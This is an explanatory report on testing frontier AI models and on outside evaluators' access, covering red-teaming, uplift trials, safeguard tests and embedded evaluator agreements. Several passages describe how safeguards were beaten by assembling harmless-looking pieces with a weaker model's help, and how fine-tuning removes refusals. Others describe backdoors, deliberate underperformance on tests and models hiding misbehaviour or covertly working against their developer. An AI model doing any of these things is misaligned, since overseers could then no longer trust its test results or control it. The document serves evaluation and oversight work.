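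Tools can hold back human testers too. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reported that teams in the 16-hour biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 had significant operational problems, which it attributed to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model. An attacker with a better set-up might have got further.

Testers cannot try everything, so they aim to match the effort a relevant attacker would make. A novice might use ready-made tools and well-known jailbreaks, while a well-funded group could retrain the model. Attackers' techniques also improve after release, sometimes quickly, so a model that fails a test at launch may pass it months later with better prompts or software.

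For this reason developers leave a margin below the threshold. Suppose experts decide that a score of 80 on some test would signal danger, and they estimate from experience that better prompts and tools could add 15 points within a year. The developer should then act at 65. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests giving results an expiry date, after which the developer tests again. The 15 points are hard to estimate, and a similar difficulty led Anthropic to drop its sixfold buffer.

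### Red-teaming by experts

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model as an attacker would and judge how much it helps. They can follow up a promising answer or notice an error that an automatic grader would miss. Specialists are scarce, and their time is the main cost of this method.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The chemistry result is hard to rely on because there were so few raters and they disagreed so widely.

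Another exercise tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

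This result bears directly on the CB-2 question of whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. It still placed the model below CB-2 because the experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, did not challenge weak questions and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Anthropic reported no results from teams without the model, so the exercise cannot separate the model's contribution from what the biologists already knew.

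When red-teamers think a model may have removed a barrier, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or measure the effect in an experiment.

### Uplift studies

Uplift studies give the most direct evidence about human misuse and are the most expensive step. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running them from time to time rather than for every release.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology, which tested whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience in the relevant techniques. Between June and August 2025, participants attended an average of 37 out of 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, for a total of more than 22,000 hours.

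The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Everyone had received four hours of training in using such models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Participants had five tasks, starting with accurate pipetting. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type common in gene therapy. The last was measuring RNA. Together these resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

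Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also found no significant difference on any single task when they counted everyone in the trial, although the group with models did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment.

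The models seem to have helped people get started. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. These participants had more trouble with DNA assembly, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows sterile technique better than text.

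After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made no difference or hindered people, but they are unlikely to have made success more than about 2.6 times as likely.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virus-makers within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were far lower, so if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying to make a weapon.

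The study also differed from a real attack. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, but participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and some made little use of the models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

It also cannot show what newer models do. Models have improved since the summer of 2025, and novices have had more practice with them. Some later evidence suggests that newer models help more. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The average score was 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. These figures are not comparable with completion rates in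 Hong's laboratory, but they give reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds.

Anthropic also lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but its chapter on chemical and biological risks reports no control-group results. Readers therefore cannot work out how much difference the model made.

### When a test cannot rule a capability out

At any of these stages, a developer may be unable to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability. The cautious response is to assume that it does. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that required its ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. It has treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities for similar reasons.

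The argument that such a model is safe depends on the safeguards, and the next tests have to show that they work.

### Testing the safeguards

Testers need to run safeguard tests on the product customers will use, with its filters on. For Mythos 5.1, that meant testing its public version, Fable 5.1. Fable has two layers of cybersecurity screening. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to hacking, and a separate model helps decide whether to block it.

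Anthropic measured how many harmful examples this system caught and how often it blocked legitimate work. It also tested the system against an adaptive automated attacker, built from a model that does not refuse. The attacker could make up to 400 calls to the protected model, and after each block it could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An attack counted as successful only if an automatic check confirmed that it had worked, for example that it had encrypted a victim's files.

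Human testers from one contractor, Trajectory Labs, also searched Fable 5.1 for weaknesses, spending about 74 hours and sending over 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak, but in four sessions they got a working attack by having a weaker model help assemble harmless-looking pieces. A developer that finds a serious gap changes the safeguard and tests it again, or restricts who can use the model.

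### What a clean result is worth

Testers often report that they tried something many times and it never worked. This is more reassuring the more times they tried. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try. The chance that 50 independent tries all miss the flaw is 0.99^50, or 61%. With 300 tries, the chance falls to 5%.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find an upper bound on the failure rate after 50 tries with no failures. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 6%, which is the 95% upper bound. For more than about 20 tries, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same figure.

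| Independent tries, none successful | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 flaw | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 8 | 92% | 31% |
| 50 | 61% | 6% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |

The table applies equally to capabilities. If a model fails a task in all eight attempts, its true success rate may still be nearly a third.

Rare flaws matter because a popular model handles so many requests. If a flaw appears once in 10,000 tries, testers who make 6,500 independent tries would miss it about half the time. If attackers then made a million attempts on the released model, they would succeed about 100 times.

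Real tries are not independent because testers reuse their ideas, so a clean result is usually weaker evidence than the table suggests. A team might make 50 tries by wording each of five approaches in ten ways, but it has then sampled only five approaches. If one approach in 100 defeats a safeguard every time and the others never do, the team will miss the flaw 95% of the time. Tries by one person, or against one snapshot of a model, have similar blind spots.

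Attackers learn from each refusal and share what works, so they may easily reach a flaw that random testing would almost never find. Anthropic's automated attacker imitates some of this learning. Its 400 calls therefore test persistence better than 400 random requests would, but testers cannot count them as 400 independent tries in the formula. Testers can make a clean result more informative by reporting how many distinct approaches they used as well as how many requests they sent.

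### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The larger problem for a safety team is losing evidence of safety. A low score on a test of a skill needed to cause harm is a reason to think a model safe, but a saturated test can't provide that reason because every new model scores near the top. It also doesn't show how much further a model's ability extends.

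Cybersecurity tests have quickly become too easy. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that it had retired the CyberGym benchmark because of saturation. On Anthropic's test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 trials, up from 221 for Mythos 5. It achieved full control in only 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released the same month, reports that the model scored 100% on that benchmark.

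Other tests fail because they measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. The automatic grader could reject designs that might work and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus.

Developers respond with harder tests, often built on unpublished data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of OpenAI's. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI calls both exploratory. It takes time to learn what score on a new test should cause concern, and 21 experiments are too few to detect small differences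 between models.

### The judgement for those who decide

After testing, the team writes down its results and what it thinks they mean. A useful account explains how the team chose its pass marks, how uncertain the measurements are and where the team may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. Most developers keep the testers separate from the team that builds the model. The Frontier Model Forum also describes separating testers from the executives who make the launch decision, so that testers can report bad news without being responsible for the launch date. Some developers have internal reviewers challenge the methods, or have testers record their plans and scoring rules beforehand so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

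There is little time for this testing. The Forum estimated that testing for bottlenecks takes from a few days to a couple of weeks once the team has the candidate model, and longer if testers find something worrying. Outside testers are also short of time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records access on 26 October, preliminary findings four days later and a public release on 17 November.

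Developers can gain time by testing an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic did for much of its human testing of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic called that snapshot representative, but the Forum judged that methods for checking whether a model has changed too much between snapshots were unreliable. Anthropic conceded that its evidence on alignment was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model for less time. A developer that runs short of time can apply safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result and finish the tests during a limited release.

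The judgement may also rest heavily on staff opinion, as it did when Anthropic decided whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. The company no longer ran its automated research tests because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It wrote that the most significant factor was its staff's experience of using the model, and that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It described shortcomings such as stating guesses as facts and ignoring instructions, but quoted no specific examples.

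Anthropic had one relevant measurement, CoBench, in which a model sees the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at some past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly below the older Opus 5, although staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact of the test, since Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations.

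That explanation may be right, and people who work with a model every day notice failures that no benchmark covers. But they can misjudge how much it helps them. In a survey for the April 2026 system card, Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at around four times, which METR suspected was too high. Staff also know which answer would allow the launch to go ahead. Anthropic could make their opinion stronger evidence by asking them to write down, before they use a new model, which tasks it would have to complete to change their minds. It could also have the results graded by people who don't know which model did the work.

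## Choosing the kind of outside review and the access it needs

A developer can reach a wrong conclusion about a model by using tests that measure the wrong thing, running a good test badly, or claiming more in its written argument than the results support. A reviewer who looks for one of these errors can easily miss the others. It therefore helps to decide which error matters most before settling how long a review will last and what the reviewers will see.

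### Forms of outside review

In an independent test before release, an outside team applies its own methods to the model. OpenAI arranged such tests for GPT-5, covering areas including long autonomous tasks, scheming and the planning of laboratory work. If several teams using different methods reach the same result, that result is less likely to be an artefact of one test. Like the developer, an outside team may miss an ability because it lacks the skill or time to find it.

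Outsiders can also repeat the developer's tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), this can expose coding errors, biased scoring and results that change with small differences in the prompt. It is most useful for scores that are surprising or fall just short of a threshold. Repeating a test doesn't help if the test is a poor measure, because the second team will get the same misleading score.

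A review of methods can catch a poor measure. Reviewers read the test designs, scoring rules and statistics, and check, for instance, whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. They don't run the model, so they miss errors that appear only when someone does. For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI shared records of test runs with the reviewers over several weeks, and it later published its reasons for declining some of their recommendations.

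Subject experts can test a model directly. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version that would answer any request and asked them to try their own biological scenarios. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. But without an uplift study, experts can only estimate how a novice would cope, and they may fill a gap in the instructions without realising it.

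Government testers can draw on classified knowledge, and developers have trusted them with sensitive details. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes several versions of their classifiers and told them about known weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless doubt that governments could do most of the reviewing, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with the industry. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly so that no single institution holds all the power over AI oversight. Findings based on secret information are also hard for anyone else to check.

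Reviewers of a risk report examine the developer's reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. It published an original review and an updated one, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. This kind of review can expose weak inferences, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence of safety. However, reviewers who only read documents cannot tell whether a safeguard works as described.

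Outside reviewers can offer an informed second opinion on arguments about whether AI systems might escape human control, but they can't verify much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that nobody has settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies do not make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either.

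Embedded evaluators can follow a problem from one system to another, question the staff responsible, and see how the company uses its models internally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that an arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026 gives six METR employees company equipment and workspace. Even a short stay can be productive. According to METR, one of its employees found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. But embedded evaluators still have to choose where to look, and a company could hide things from them.

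### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade reviews on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence each review supports. The levels use three common terms for access. With black-box access, reviewers send requests to a model and read its responses. With grey-box access, they also see part of the model's internal workings, and with white-box access they see all of them.

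| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions of one system; chains of thought; filters that reviewers can switch off; some internal information | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training records; safety documents; past incidents; interviews across teams | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice |
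| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; reading documents | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Automated monitoring of models and computing power; review of major decisions as they happen | Verification built into hardware; tests of chips for tampering; attacks on the monitoring itself |
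| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Collusion; compromised monitoring or chips | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
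| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Reviewers reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Reviewers can see all major training runs, and computing records show none above the agreed size went undisclosed | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
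| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The levels differ mainly in how much reviewers must trust the company. At level 1, they take its statements largely at face value. At level 2, they rely mostly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Level 4 is for situations where that assumption would be reckless, such as checking that the United States and China were both keeping an AI safety agreement.

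Higher levels also cover more of the company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Reviewers might correctly find that a company's main product is well protected but miss an internal model with wider permissions and few protections. They might also test a filter that the company later relaxes. Brundage and colleagues call these problems "abstraction errors", and their remedy is to review the whole company.

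In January 2026 they rated the best practice at the time as level 1, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. They expected level 2 to become feasible in the first half of that year. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The deepest engagements of 2026 fall between levels 1 and 2. In its February and March pilot at four developers, METR saw raw chains of thought and looked at how the companies used AI agents internally. The pilot was broader than a typical level 1 review, but it lasted only four weeks. METR's autumn work on automated research at Anthropic came closer to level 2 because METR had the private risk report and extensive other data, but it covered only one area of risk at one company. A full level 2 review would also repeat a sample of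 the company's tests and check that the models tested were the ones in use.

None of these engagements reached level 3, which requires authority to examine anything and an oversight body that receives the unredacted findings. Many pre-release tests are lighter than level 1.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Charnock and colleagues wrote their guide to access because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. Each row below lists a flaw and the access reviewers need to find it reliably.

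| Access | What reviewers can do with it | A flaw that would otherwise stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access before release | Test the model with their own questions and tasks | A dangerous ability, while the company can still delay the release |
| Several checkpoints | Compare versions from different points in training | Misbehaviour that the model once showed openly and has learned to conceal |
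| Versions without safeguards | Get answers that the public product would refuse or block | Dangerous knowledge behind a refusal |
| Chain of thought | Read the model's reasoning | Deliberate failure on a test |
| Grey-box access | See the probabilities behind each answer; train the model further | A harmful answer too rare to turn up in ordinary testing |
| White-box access | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | A backdoor with a trigger that no tester would guess |
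| Internal documents | Compare public claims with the company's records | Unfavourable results that the company left out |
| Staff interviews | Ask how people made decisions | A safety rule that staff routinely ignore |

Access to the chain of thought may help reviewers tell whether a model gave a wrong answer deliberately or because it couldn't answer correctly. The answer alone looks the same in both cases. OpenAI gave several outside groups direct access to the chain of thought for this purpose. A chain of thought that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance is weaker evidence than one that does, because it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

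Grey-box access helps testers estimate how likely rare failures are, because they can see the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a harmful reply has three tokens, with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 50%, each calculated after the tokens before it. The chance of the whole reply is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Testers with the probabilities could calculate this almost at once, while testers who saw only the model's answers would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once. However, testers must already have a particular reply in mind to make this calculation. The model could express the same harmful content in many other ways, so the true risk is higher than the figure for one wording.

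Many grey-box arrangements also let testers fine-tune the model. A small amount of extra training can remove refusals and bring back abilities that seemed absent. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or that anyone can download.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model to be triggered by a particular input. The model's answers look normal without that input, so even a very large number of ordinary tests may find nothing. White-box testers can examine activations, the values a model computes as it processes text, for signs of the hidden behaviour. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output, to search for inputs that trigger it. Charnock and colleagues found that white-box methods had worked best on openly available models, but that no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed one. The case for white-box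 access is therefore strong in principle, but there is little practical evidence from the companies where it would matter most.

Even with full access to a model, reviewers learn little about how the company runs it. No test of the public product, for example, would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractor chats. Reviewers would have needed records of how the company had set up its systems, or a conversation with someone who knew. Interviews can also reveal habits that nobody writes down, such as cutting corners when a launch is close.

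Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels:

- Access level 1 provides black-box access, including checkpoints, chains of thought and versions without safeguards, with basic information about training and more detail about safeguards. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- Access level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the responses of safety filters and a detailed account of the company's test methods. It suits models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
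- Access level 3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It suits a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the outside result.

These access levels describe what reviewers receive, while the assurance levels describe how much confidence the finished review supports. A team with access level 3 could still do a poor review. Documents also label the same access differently. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box access, but a later framework that borrows their levels places it in the grey-box tier. Brundage and colleagues list the raw scores behind token probabilities under black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat them as grey-box. A published review is clearer if it lists what the reviewers could see and do.

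### Time as a form of access

Even with excellent access, a reviewer who has only three days will mostly run existing tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests, build software for the model to work with, or repeat failed runs. In April 2025, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software, and that it expected more effort to bring out better performance. Later that year, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

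The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given outsiders longer. Practice has since become more varied. METR had about 20 business days in its early 2026 pilot. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra about 16 business days before the model's release, but reported preliminary findings within the first week. Embedded evaluators can start before a release candidate exists and work for months.

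A longer review requires the developer to assign staff to help the evaluators for more time, and it may delay a launch. The model may also change during the review, so the findings may apply to a version nobody will use. Deeper access can partly make up for a shorter review. For example, evaluators who can see token probabilities need fewer runs to get a precise result. Extra documents help less in a short review because evaluators have little time to read them.

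### Why developers limit access

Developers mainly worry about theft of the model's files, loss of trade secrets, and leaks of dangerous information. Someone who copied the files could run the model without the company's safeguards. Details of training methods could help a competitor. METR reports that Anthropic said its redactions from the autumn assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Test records may contain hazardous details about a pathogen or working ways to bypass a safeguard.

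Access that improves a review can also make the model easier to steal. The probabilities a model returns help testers find rare harmful answers, but researchers have also used them to work out details of a model's size and structure and to copy part of a commercial model.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the security risks of giving outsiders access to AI models. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere. The study rated permission to alter a model's internal workings as the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. Sending requests and seeing test results carried the least risk overall, but no kind of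 access was free of risk, since an attacker could use even a list of a model's known weaknesses to decide where to start.

A company that gives an evaluator its secrets depends on the evaluator's defences as well as its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its systems, and they tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that staff had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believed no sensitive information was lost, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

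The best-known leak involving outside researchers happened in 2023, when Meta sent the files for its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Most reviews don't require handing over a model's files. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical, and most of their examples don't involve third-party evaluation. The evidence supports strictly controlling access much more than refusing it.

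### Making deep access safer

The simplest protection against theft is to keep the model's files on the developer's computers. Reviewers can send instructions through a controlled interface that returns results, such as those of a fine-tuning experiment, without releasing the model. For more sensitive work, they can use monitored machines at the developer's offices. Reviewers could still remember or copy what they see with either method, so developers also log which files they open and limit each person's access to what the task requires.

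A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer chip, could run a test without showing the developer the questions or the evaluator the model. Hiding the questions matters because a developer that sees them can train later models to do well on the test. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but by January 2026 it had run only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

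Trade secrets require different precautions, since an evaluator may work for several competitors and unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. A developer could also divide its secrets among reviewers so that few people see everything, but a reviewer who sees only one part may miss a problem that arises from how the parts fit together.

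Hurel and colleagues match each threat with technical, procedural and contractual controls. For stolen credentials, they propose hardware security keys, staff training and a duty to report breaches. To keep old accounts from staying open, they propose that access expire automatically and that the contract set an end date. Evaluators would have to destroy data after the work and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within an agreed number of hours. Developers would be responsible for the technical controls, and both sides would share most of the others.

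They also want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms, set shared standards for granting and withdrawing access, and exchange information about security incidents. Agreed standards would save time, because each review now tends to start with a fresh negotiation. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer can reduce the burden on its staff by appointing one person to coordinate with the evaluators.

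### A modest update and a model near a threshold

Suppose a developer has an update that scores slightly below its best model on every test of dangerous capability. Outsiders have already reviewed the stronger model, and the update will have the same safeguards. Reviewers mainly need to check whether the earlier assessment still applies. They could repeat a few of the most important tests on a version without safeguards, then confirm that the filters work on the version customers will use. They should also test the update itself for deception.

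Access level 1 is enough for this. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be sufficient when a model is far from a threshold, so the review needn't be a full audit. Six separate reviews a year at assurance level 1 would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million on Brundage's estimates. A developer that releases updates this often would probably do better with a standing agreement with one evaluator, paying for a deeper review only when the quick checks find something unexpected.

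Now suppose the same company is training a model that matches experts on its biology tests, so that staff can no longer rule out that it has reached the higher threshold. Outside specialists should review the test methods while the company can still change them. Evaluators could begin with a late checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final version. To check that any low score was genuine, they would need to see the chain of thought and be able to fine-tune the model. Biologists could test the model with their own scenarios, and government testers could compare the results with what they know about real weapons programmes.

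A separate team should try to defeat the safeguards. Reviewers would then read the unredacted risk report and interview the staff whose judgement it relies on. This amounts to assurance level 2, which takes months and costs at least $1 million. If the company plans to use the model widely among its own staff before release, embedded evaluators should be in place before that use begins. The case for white-box access is much stronger if the decision to release depends on the outside result.

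If the company wants to launch before the reviewers can determine whether the model has crossed the threshold, the reviewers should spend the remaining time testing whether the safeguards for the higher tier work.

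## Agreeing the terms with outside evaluators

Once a developer and an evaluator have chosen a kind of review, they must agree on its terms: what the evaluator may examine, who pays, what the evaluator may publish, and who decides when they disagree. If evaluators can read everything but publish very little, the public learns little more than it would have from the company. In autumn 2026, AI companies promised outsiders much deeper access than before, and several evaluators then published the terms they had obtained.

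### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to pace the development of their most capable models. Companies would have little reason to trust each other's promises unless outsiders could check them, so Amodei proposed that each company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

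On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access for outside evaluators "a great idea". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this as a vow to give evaluators such access to OpenAI's internal systems. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed. The Accord's four commitments include partnering with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by critics of voluntary oversight.

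These promises differ in how much they require. A company could meet the Accord's commitment by hiring one evaluator for a narrow review, but employee-like access implies that evaluators can look around much as staff would. Much of the later argument about OpenAI comes from people judging its programme against one promise or the other.

### Five agreements

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November.

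| Agreement | Size and length | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | METR publishes its risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions; special rule for what staff say |
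| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, then OpenAI's monitoring | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | OpenAI's general protocols for embedded assessments |
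| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models, using Goodfire's own platform | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

Goodfire does interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Unlike the others' work, Goodfire's is therefore mainly meant to help OpenAI find and fix problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed it but thought it looked much like contract work.

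### Scope, and who may widen it

A precise scope makes it easier to tell whether reviewers have answered the question they were set. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that demanding tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

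The claim about internal use will probably be the hardest to establish with selected access, because it is a claim that something has never happened. Suppose Apollo examined 3,000 randomly chosen sessions of internal use and recognised no attempt at subversion. By the same arithmetic testers use for safeguards, up to about one session in 1,000 could still contain an attempt. If OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions, up to about 1,000 of them could contain one. To narrow the range, Apollo would need far more records, or leads from staff about where to look.

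Evaluators often learn what they need only after they begin, so the right to widen the scope is valuable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its team may ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure gives OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable requests, but it can't replace evidence that OpenAI withholds.

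METR has more freedom within a narrower area. Its first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI agreed that METR could set its own priorities within that run and revise its searches and experiments as it learned more, without negotiating each step. The agreement does not give METR the same freedom to investigate other runs.

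### Payment, staff and conflicts of interest

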